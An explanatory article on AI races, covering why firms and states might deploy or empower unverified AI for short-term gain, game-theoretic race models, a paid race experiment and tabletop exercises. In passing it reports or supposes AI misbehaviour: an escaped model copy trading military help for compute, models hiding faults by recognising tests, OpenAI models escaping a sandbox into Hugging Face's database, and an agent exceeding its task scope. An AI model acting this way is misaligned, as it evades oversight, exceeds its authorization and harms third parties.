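# Why governments and firms might side with powerful AI for short-term advantage, and what could stop them

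## What does it mean to side with a powerful AI for short-term advantage?

Siding with an AI means giving an AI system power, resources or protection to gain on rivals while the system's safety is still in doubt. A government or company can do this without trusting the AI or sharing its aims. A company may want to win customers before a competitor does, and a government may want military help it cannot find elsewhere. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance worry about such choices because one party gains soon, while much of the danger falls on everyone later, if at all.

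The setting is usually an AI race, a competition in which the participants believe that being first to build or use more capable AI brings a large advantage. The participants include frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the highest level of capability, and states that want to lead or fear falling behind. This belief is enough to start a race even if it is wrong, because a firm that expects the winner to take the whole market will hurry either way.

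### Early deployment, deference and bargain

Early deployment means using an AI before anyone has established that it is safe. For example, a company might have six weeks of safety tests left to run on a new model, but release it immediately when a competitor announces a launch for the following week.

Use inside the company counts too, since developers put new models to work on their own code and experiments before customers see them. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that in many cases developers have not put safeguards on this internal use. Deadlines also put pressure on testing. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees warned OpenAI's executives about weak security around new models, and that the executives replied that testing had to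 move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says that it is committed to safety. The exchange is evidence of pressure on testing, but it does not show that OpenAI launched a model before finishing its tests.

Deference means letting an AI's judgement settle decisions that people formally still make. For example, a general staff might have an AI adviser that ranks possible operations. In the first year the officers overrule it fairly often, but it mostly turns out to have been right, and an officer who overrules it and fails finds the decision hard to defend. By the third year nobody overrules it, although the officers still sign every order.

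The general staff in that example is hypothetical. The evidence for deference comes from experiments and from medicine, where researchers call the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. Participants corrected the AI's mistakes less often when corrections took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Labelling data is very different from planning a war, but automation bias requires only that a tool is usually right and that checking it takes effort, and both are true for a military staff under time pressure.

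Deference also differs from a deliberate transfer of power to AI, the idea that critics attacked as "handoverism" in late 2026. The blogger thezvi followed that dispute in *AI #197*. People could debate and vote on such a transfer, but deference can grow without anyone choosing it.

In a bargain, an AI pursuing its own goals trades help for resources, access or protection. Suppose the makers of a powerful model stop trusting it and try to shut it down, but a copy survives and contacts the government of a weak state. The copy offers military technology in exchange for being run in the state's national data centres, and the state accepts.

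This kind of bargain is a forecast and has not happened, although people have already released AI systems too soon and deferred to them. The example is based on AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from a research nonprofit. Releasing a faulty system too soon or relying on it too much can do damage even if the system has no plans of its own, but a bargain requires an AI that has aims, can negotiate and can deliver what it offers.

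### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The question is practical because AI already offers a large advantage. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks that mostly involve software, and reports that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026, as thezvi noted in *AI #196*.

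AI developers feel the advantage in their own work. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that between March and October, the share of research tasks its AI agents finish alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run finished models, and people remain central to the research. Even so, when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These are survey answers from enthusiastic users, but they give a rough idea of what a developer would lose by switching its agents off for three months to check them.

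Each round of faster AI development also leaves less time to verify a model before it starts helping to build the next one, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors). Rodriguez recounts the findings of METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number.

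### Misaligned AI and loss of control

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. "Goal" here means a pattern in what the system does and doesn't imply consciousness. The problem arises because developers train a model by strengthening whatever behaviour scores well, and the score can be a poor measure of what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no more likely to answer correctly. A model can also learn the wrong goal even when the score is sensible. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

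Tests do not reliably expose such faults. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous tendency may stay hidden until the model is deployed. A developer can therefore have real doubts about the safety of a model that has passed every test.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It may come about actively, when an AI evades or disables oversight, or passively, when people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer go back to making them themselves. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control. The AI must be able to undermine control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have placed it where it has the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do.

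Siding with an AI mostly affects its opportunity to cause harm, and need not make it more capable or more inclined to cause it. A company that releases a model early gives it access to the world, and a government that hosts one gives it computers and perhaps a way into the armed forces. Experts disagree widely about how likely a severe loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. However, the incentive to take the risk exists even if the risk is low.

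### The safety externality

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that an action brings to others. A safety externality is the part of a risk that falls on people other than the one taking it.

In a hypothetical example, a firm gains 10 from releasing a model, but the release has a 1% chance of causing an accident. The accident would cost society 5,000 in total, including 5 for the firm. The firm's expected loss is 1% of 5, or 0.05, so it expects a net gain of 9.95. Society's expected loss is 1% of 5,000, or 50, so even after counting the firm's gain of 10, society is 40 worse off on average. The externality is the difference between the two expected losses, 49.95.

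Better safety research would not change this firm's decision. The most it can lose is 5 and it gains 10, so it profits from the release even if an accident is certain. For society, the release is worthwhile only if the chance of an accident is below 0.2%, because an accident does 5,000 in damage and 0.2% of that is 10. A 1% risk would deter the firm only if it expected to pay for more than a fifth of the damage, or 1,000.

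The sum leaves out what other people gain. If customers got a further 60 in value from the model, society would come out ahead by 20 and the release would be good, but the firm would have released it even without that benefit.

A real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability. They broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and held the answers to the test. Hugging Face suffered the break-in even though OpenAI had chosen how to run the test. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the incident to a new aeroplane that falls out of the sky on a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers.

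Sometimes a firm's own interest is enough to make it careful. In September 2026, OpenAI declined to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not stay well enough within the scope and authorization of its tasks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. An agent that oversteps its instructions can harm strangers, but it is also a bad product that customers would complain about. The externality is most serious when customers are satisfied and the harm falls on other people.

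### The prisoner's dilemma

A rival adds another pressure because it can create a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but when both do so they end up worse off than if both had held back.

Suppose two equal firms compete for a market worth 10. If they launch at the same time, early or late, they share it. If only one launches early, it takes everything. Every early launch also does expected harm of 2 to each firm, for instance through an accident that damages the whole industry.

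| | B finishes its tests | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes its tests** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 8 |
| **A launches early** | A gets 8, B gets −2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B finishes its tests, A gets 8 by launching early and 5 by waiting. If B launches early, A gets 1 by doing the same and −2 by waiting. A therefore launches early in either case. B reasons the same way, so each firm ends up with 1 when both could have had 5 by waiting. Both firms may understand this and still be unable to avoid it alone.

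The result depends on the numbers. If each early launch did harm of 6 to both firms instead of 2, each firm would do better to finish its tests even if the other did not. Researchers use formal race models to work out when rivals face this dilemma and when they don't. The table also omits harm to people outside the two firms, so firms that escaped the dilemma could still do the public great harm.

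### Three reasons for taking the risk

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats races, corporate indifference and coordination failures as separate "risk amplifiers", which make every other AI risk more likely and more severe. It also helps to separate the motives for siding with an AI, because a remedy for one may not address another.

The cost may fall mostly on others, as in the example of the firm that bears 5 out of 5,000. The remedy in that case is to make whoever takes the risk pay for it, through liability for damage, compulsory insurance or fines.

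The decision-maker's term may also be short. Suppose the law did make the firm pay the full 5,000, but an accident would take six years to appear. The firm's expected loss is now 50, but the expected loss is close to zero for a chief executive who plans to leave in three years and whose bonus depends on this year's sales. A minister with an election next spring is in a similar position. Raising the firm's liability further will not help much unless its owners can pass the cost on to the person who decides. Deferring the executive's pay for several years would help more, as would giving the government's decision to a body whose members outlast the minister.

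Finally, the decision-maker may expect a rival to take the risk anyway. Even a government that planned decades ahead and would itself suffer all the harm might reason that holding back would forfeit the gain without removing the danger. In a similar argument, reported by CBS News, opponents of an AI slowdown say that restrictions on research could let China overtake the United States. Penalizing one competitor does not address this concern and could shift business to the other. The remedy has to bind both sides and include verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement.

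This last reason is easy to overstate. It rests on a prediction about the rival that may be wrong, and it often assumes that one side's restraint would achieve nothing. If two releases each carry an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1.99%. If one side holds back, the chance falls to 1%, so a single competitor's restraint removes about half the danger even if the other goes ahead.

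## When do rivals have reason to cut safety?

In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm can only finish its tests or launch early. Real developers decide how much effort to put into safety, and they usually have some idea of how close their rivals are. Economists and AI researchers use race models to study how these conditions affect the risk. The best-known model dates from 2013, and later ones build on it.

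### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

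The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI turns out safe rather than causing a disaster. Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9, while another has 1.2 and 0.3. Subtracting safety from capability gives them scores of 0.6 and 0.9, so the less capable team wins. The chance of disaster is then 70%, because it depends only on the winner's safety level.

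A team that builds a safe AI gets a payoff of 1, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival succeeding. At enmity 0 the team doesn't care who builds the safe AI, and at enmity 1 a rival's safe AI is as bad for it as a disaster. Two firms that could both prosper from AI have low enmity, while two governments that each expect the other to use AI to dominate them have high enmity.

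Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, the derivation takes only a few lines.

Let the leader choose a safety level s. The laggard can win only by making up the whole lead through weaker precautions, so its own safety must be just below s − lead. Winning that way gives it an expected payoff of about s − lead. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. The laggard gains nothing by undercutting as long as

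s − lead ≤ (1 − e) × s

which simplifies to e × s ≤ lead. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

safety = lead / enmity

or 1 if the division gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. The leader can't go higher, because the laggard would then find it worthwhile to overtake.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The laggard would have to drop its own safety to 0.2 to win. Winning that way is worth 0.2 to the laggard, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so it gains nothing by cutting safety that far. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level of 0.4, and would prefer to do so because winning would be worth 0.4 and conceding 0.3.

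With the same lead and an enmity of 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes full precautions and the danger disappears. These results show that the danger can be large even when every team dislikes disaster and nobody miscalculates. The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured enmity or capability on such a scale.

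### Enmity, information and the number of teams

The formula covers one pair of teams with one lead. To compare whole races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race, because a team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions. They then vary what the teams know. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2.

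| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between rivals never makes the race safer, because it raises the value of winning without making a disaster worse. But it may take a lot of enmity to make a weak competitor reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before learning to control their risks, finds that in a moderately hostile rivalry, a laggard holds back a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

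The number of teams matters for a different reason. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, so each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. But the cut makes disaster more likely only if that team wins, which happens 1/n of the time. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives a safety level of μ / (e × n), again capped at 1. With more teams, each has less reason to worry about its own carelessness, because another team will probably build the AI.

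When capabilities are public, extra teams also reduce the best team's average lead over the second-best. That lead is μ / (n + 1), so in the table it shrinks from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five, and a smaller lead leaves less room for safety.

However, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then cut safety the most, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. If skill matters enough, this outweighs the extra competition. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%.

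Information raises the danger because a team that knows where it stands in the race can judge when cutting safety will work. Without that knowledge, it can't tell whether a cut would win the race or only make a certain victory more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state of ignorance, since organisations knew their resources but not which approach would succeed.

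In this model, teams are always safest, or tied for safest, when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. But if teams already know their own, learning their rivals' can reduce the risk, because a team with a comfortable lead can see that it can be careful without losing that lead. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, two teams face a 78% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and 67% when both capabilities are public.

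### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so between evenly matched teams the smallest cut in safety wins the whole prize. Research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the payoffs but let luck affect who wins. They call the score's influence on the outcome "decisiveness", m. If one state's score is 0.2 higher after accounting for both states' precautions, that state wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 model, with the same lead / enmity rule.

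Adding luck to the model gives equal rivals a reason to take some precautions. When neither state has a lead, the 2013 formula gives a safety level of 0, which makes disaster certain. In the version with luck, a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by m/4 times the size of the cut. It also lowers the state's expected payoff by half the size of the cut, because the state wins half the time anyway. These two effects balance at a safety level of 2 / (m × enmity). At an enmity of 0.5, two equal states take full precautions if m is 4 or less. The chance of disaster is 60% if m is 10 and 90% if m is 40.

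Rivals' beliefs about decisiveness therefore matter as much as how close the race is. A government that thinks AI progress follows predictably from more chips and more engineers will see a larger reward for cutting safety than one that thinks the next breakthrough could come from anywhere. For this reason, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the risk.

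Luck also changes how information affects safety. Public knowledge of capabilities makes distant rivals relax and close rivals cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with an enmity of 0.9, in which public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6 and private knowledge is safer above that. So the earlier warning about information applies mainly to races that a small lead would decide, and secrecy would not make every race safer.

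They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A competitor may have an accident while testing a system that never wins, as in the Hugging Face break-in. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and so is less cautious. When states don't know their capabilities and enmity is 0.9, this lowers the safety level by 45%, unless the cap of 1 was limiting it. A state that minds a disaster less will cut safety more, and a careful state facing it will also cut more.

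### More firms, and a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) applies similar reasoning to firms competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In its model, each firm divides limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Putting more into safety slows a firm down, making it less likely to reach AGI first, but lowers the chance of catastrophe if it does get there first.

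Dividing the same total resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, because each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Five developers will together spend less on making the technology safe than two with the same total resources, even though customers may well get better and cheaper products from the five.

There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

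For example, suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, every firm loses 150 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 50%. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose 25 by building AGI, so it would not try. Now suppose a rival is certain to build one. A firm that stays out expects to lose 75. If it enters with an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only 50, so it has reason to enter.

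In this example the firm's entry doesn't add to the danger. If it raised the chance of catastrophe to 60%, the firm would expect to lose 70 and would still enter. It would stay out only if its entry pushed the chance above 62.5%. A firm can therefore believe that AGI is a bad bet for everyone, itself included, and still have reason to join the race and make it more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this is why some AI companies ask for industry-wide rules while spending billions on the technology. A rule that slows all of them relieves each one of the pressure to keep up.

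The effect of extra resources on safety also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number, they can also make it safer, because a firm that expects to gain from AGI has a reason to protect that gain. Above it, they raise the chance of catastrophe. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms but increase it when there are few.

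### Why a promise of caution can slow a rival

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its competitors should slow down in response, and everyone may end up better off.

In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, suppose the leader binds itself to complete safety. The laggard can then win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%. The laggard's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The leader loses the race but still gets half of 0.8, or 0.4, the same as before. With a lead of 0.1, the leader gains too, because its payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.45.

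The commitment has to be credible because the leader would be tempted to break it. Once the laggard has relaxed to 0.8, the leader could win by dropping slightly below complete safety. A laggard that expects this will not relax. A public statement of good intentions would do little to change that expectation, but a step that is hard to reverse, such as signing a binding contract or transferring computing power to safety work, might do more.

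The leader also has no selfish reason to make the promise at an enmity of 1, because it gets nothing from a rival's safe win. This is one reason to expect commitments to work better between companies than between hostile governments.

### What rivals can see of each other

In all these models, competitors choose their level of safety once, but real developers can watch each other and change course as the danger grows. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. Both earn profits throughout, and each earns more when its own technology is better and less when its rival's is better. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

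A firm in this position compares the percentage by which further development raises its profits each year with the yearly risk that development will make it lose everything. While the growth in profit is larger, the firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. Once the risk is larger, the firm would like to stop, provided that its rival stops too.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the growth in profit, because a firm that stops there knows the other will see it and stop too. The race then ends, but the outcome can still be bad for the public because the firms consider only their own profits.

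Delay can change that. A firm that stops first stands still while its rival keeps advancing, and it remains exposed to a disaster until the rival notices. If noticing takes long enough, racing forever becomes self-enforcing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, with a year as the unit of time, this would require a firm to take more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival had stopped. The danger in that example is extreme, which gives both firms a strong reason to stop, and delay would be more harmful if the danger were milder. Even so, slow detection alone doesn't look like the main obstacle to stopping.

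Distrust is more harmful. If each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival would never stop, whatever the danger, then no firm will stop in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain eventually.

A modest improvement in monitoring could undo a fragile agreement to stop, even if a large improvement would secure it. Suppose, with the same numbers, that each firm thinks there is only a one in 12 chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the firms can still stop together, although racing forever is also possible. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, and so neither stops. Below seven months, the proof arrives soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

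This information differs from that in the 2013 model, which concerns rivals' capabilities. A firm that knows a rival's capability may see that it could win the race by cutting safety, whereas one that knows how a rival is behaving can reward restraint. The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, since an inspector who checks whether a developer has stopped training will probably also learn how good its models are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a related model and finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities until they deploy them.

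These results depend on the danger ending when development ends. If an advanced AI remains dangerous after everyone has stopped improving it, a firm's reason to stop depends on how fast the risk is rising. A severe but steady risk gives the firm no reason to stop, because the firm faces the same risk either way. Fudenberg and Koh call this having "nothing left to lose". A warning that AI is already very dangerous could therefore fail to slow even a firm that believes it.

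### A single winner and a shared disaster

In the early models, one team wins the whole prize. That assumption fits a race to a sudden breakthrough better than the AI industry of 2026, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell frontier models. It becomes more realistic if AI speeds up AI research so much that a small lead keeps growing. If second place is worth having, enmity is lower and so is the pressure to cut safety.

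Firms can still face pressure to race even when there is no single winner. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms earn profits and may still race until disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the motive to race into impatience, the harm that falls on others, and the contest for a prize. Only the contest requires a rival, so a company with no competitors could still move faster than is good for the public.

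States may also overestimate what they would gain by racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this argument and adds that when one state races, its opponents become more likely to race too. A state that accepts both points no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma, but the argument helps only if it persuades governments.

The assumption that everyone suffers equally in a disaster has a stronger effect on the results. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues make this assumption by giving every firm a payoff of 0 in a disaster. It fits human extinction or a permanent loss of control, but not a leak of customer data or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, which mostly hurts the company responsible and the people who relied on it. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers who skip precautions move faster but bear the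 risk alone.

A firm has no reason to race for a prize with negative expected value if the risk falls only on whoever builds it. In the example where a catastrophe costs every firm 150, a firm that stays out expects to lose 75 because the disaster reaches it anyway. If only the builder suffered, a firm that stayed out would lose nothing, so it would not race for a prize with an expected value of −25.

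Rivals also have less reason to cut safety when part of the risk falls only on the winner. Suppose the winner loses 0.5 in a disaster on top of what everyone loses. In the race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the laggard then has more to lose from winning unsafely, so the leader can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%.

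### When unsafe products also sell badly

Every model that makes safety compete with speed assumes that precautions slow a developer down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for its safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the same assumption in terms of time, in a model where two states develop AGI. The chance that the AGI is safe rises from almost zero with immediate deployment towards certainty after very long research, and each extra year adds less than the one before.

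The obvious objection is that reliable models sell better. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, and a developer whose model ignores instructions will lose business to one whose model follows them. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits this. If safety work also improves the product, the developer recovers some or all of the speed it gave up.

The 2013 model can include this with one change. Let each unit of safety cost k points of score instead of 1, where k is what remains of the cost after counting the customers that a safer product attracts. To overtake, the laggard must now cut its safety by lead / k, and the leader's best choice becomes

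safety = lead / (k × enmity)

with the same cap of 1. At a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the original cost of 1 gives a 60% chance of disaster. If customers make up for half the cost, k is 0.5 and the chance falls to 20%. If k is 0.4 or less, the leader takes full precautions.

As long as k is above zero, enmity, extra teams and information can still raise the danger, though it takes more of them. Halving k has the same effect as doubling the range of capabilities, because a team gains less by skimping on safety. When k is zero, those results no longer hold, because every team chooses complete safety whatever it thinks of its rivals, and no commitment is needed to make the others careful. A k of zero would also weaken the finding of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more firms mean less safety, because money spent on safety would no longer be taken from the race.

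The danger in *Racing to Ruin* remains even if customers pay more for dependable AI, because it comes from how far the technology has advanced, and firms cannot choose a level of safety separately. Their demand for reliability might even increase the danger, since each further advance would bring in more profit and firms would accept a higher risk before wanting to stop.

Customers can also reward only the safety they can see. A company that buys a coding agent soon finds out if the agent breaks its software, but it is unlikely to find out whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen, or whether it behaves well only when it detects a test. For visible faults, k may be close to zero or even negative, and competition should then improve safety. For hidden faults, and for harm to people who never bought the product, k stays near 1 and the original results hold. A developer under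 pressure may even move staff from hidden risks to visible ones, making its products more dependable but a disaster more likely.

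## Do people in experiments and exercises behave as the models predict?

In race models, competitors work out their best choice and expect their rivals to do the same. Real decision-makers may not reason this way, but researchers can't run controlled trials on company boards and government cabinets. They have instead paid volunteers to play simplified races, held exercises in which people act out a race between states and companies, and asked experts what they expect.

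### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up players recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each player ran a company racing against the other's. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. A game had at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players couldn't know when the race would end. A game would last nine rounds on average.

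The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe also paid slightly more in each round. Each player got 2 points if both chose Unsafe and 1 if both chose Safe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other 0.6.

Playing Unsafe raised the risk that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk was the winner's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% risk. Tied players also faced the risk, but losers did not.

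As in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, a player could win the whole prize by cutting safety slightly. Against a rival who plays Safe for nine rounds, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step. Even in the 90% group, that one move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. But if both players choose Unsafe in all nine rounds, each can expect only about 7 points.

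Fernández Domingos and Han predicted what calculating players would do by comparing four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. For the 10% and 60% groups, both players always choose Unsafe in every equilibrium. For the 90% group, the prediction is that both open with Safe and then copy each other, so neither ever plays Unsafe. The main analysis covers 338 players and their 2,888 decisions after the first round.

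| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe moves in equilibrium | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 97 | 100% | 64% |
| **60%** | 105 | 100% | 56% |
| **90%** | 136 | 0% | 56% |

People took more care than the equilibrium predicts when the risk was low or moderate, and much less than it predicts when the risk was high. Fernández Domingos and Han got closer to the observed shares by adding a good deal of randomness to how players settle on a strategy. But they chose the amount of randomness to fit the results, so the match is not an independent test of the model.

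The researchers publicly registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk to affect how often that player chose Unsafe. To measure this attitude, they first had each player pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The gamble a player picked did not predict how often that player later chose Unsafe.

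Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after the first two groups behaved differently from their original model. Players in the new group chose Unsafe more often, which suggests that a higher risk deters some people. But the difference was barely significant, and it was no longer significant after adjusting for players' age, sex, nationality and choice of gamble. The three groups also played at different times between June 2024 and July 2025. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, so some of the difference may come from who was playing.

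### Matching a rival and catching up

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. If a rival had just played Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time. These figures apply to a player who had just played Safe and was at an average position in the race.

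Falling behind also seemed to make players more likely to choose Unsafe. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result gave the paper its title, but it was significant in only one of the four versions of the analysis that included race position, and in the two simplest versions the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

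Exploratory findings like these are weaker evidence than planned tests because any large dataset contains some patterns that arose by chance. If a researcher checks 20 unrelated patterns and none is real, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. The effect of falling behind was only just significant at that level (p = 0.048). The response to a rival's Unsafe move was clearly significant in the same analysis (p = 0.001 and 0.002), but it was weaker in a different analysis that gave each pair its own general tendency to play Unsafe. There the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.3 (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each move depends on the whole game before it, so these results do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

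Earlier experiments give somewhat better support to the idea that competitors who fall behind take more risks to catch up. Fernández Domingos and Han review studies of contests and tournaments, in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. A contestant who gets nothing for second place has little to lose by gambling. But the effect also varied with the rules, gender, and whether people had won or lost before. Few of these experiments resemble a technological race, in which a risky choice speeds up progress and the danger accumulates from one round to the next.

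A setback in this game harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas disasters in most race models also harm others. In those models, competitors have less reason to cut safety when the risk is private than when it is shared. Players still chose Unsafe more than half the time, so they might race even harder if a disaster would hit them whatever they did. But some people who gamble with their own earnings would hold back if an accident could hurt others, and this game could not show that.

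The private risk also gave trailing players an unusual reason to choose Unsafe. A player certain to lose could choose it without risk and collect an extra 1.4 points per round. A company that is losing an AI race, by contrast, can still have an accident. Because every player had a rival, the experiment cannot show how many would have chosen Unsafe without competition.

### Acting out a race

In a tabletop exercise, people play the leaders of states or companies, and facilitators decide the consequences of their choices. In one called Intelligence Rising, players represent states such as the United States and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years found that AI races destabilised the simulated world. International agreements came up repeatedly in the games, as did the difficulty of making them robust.

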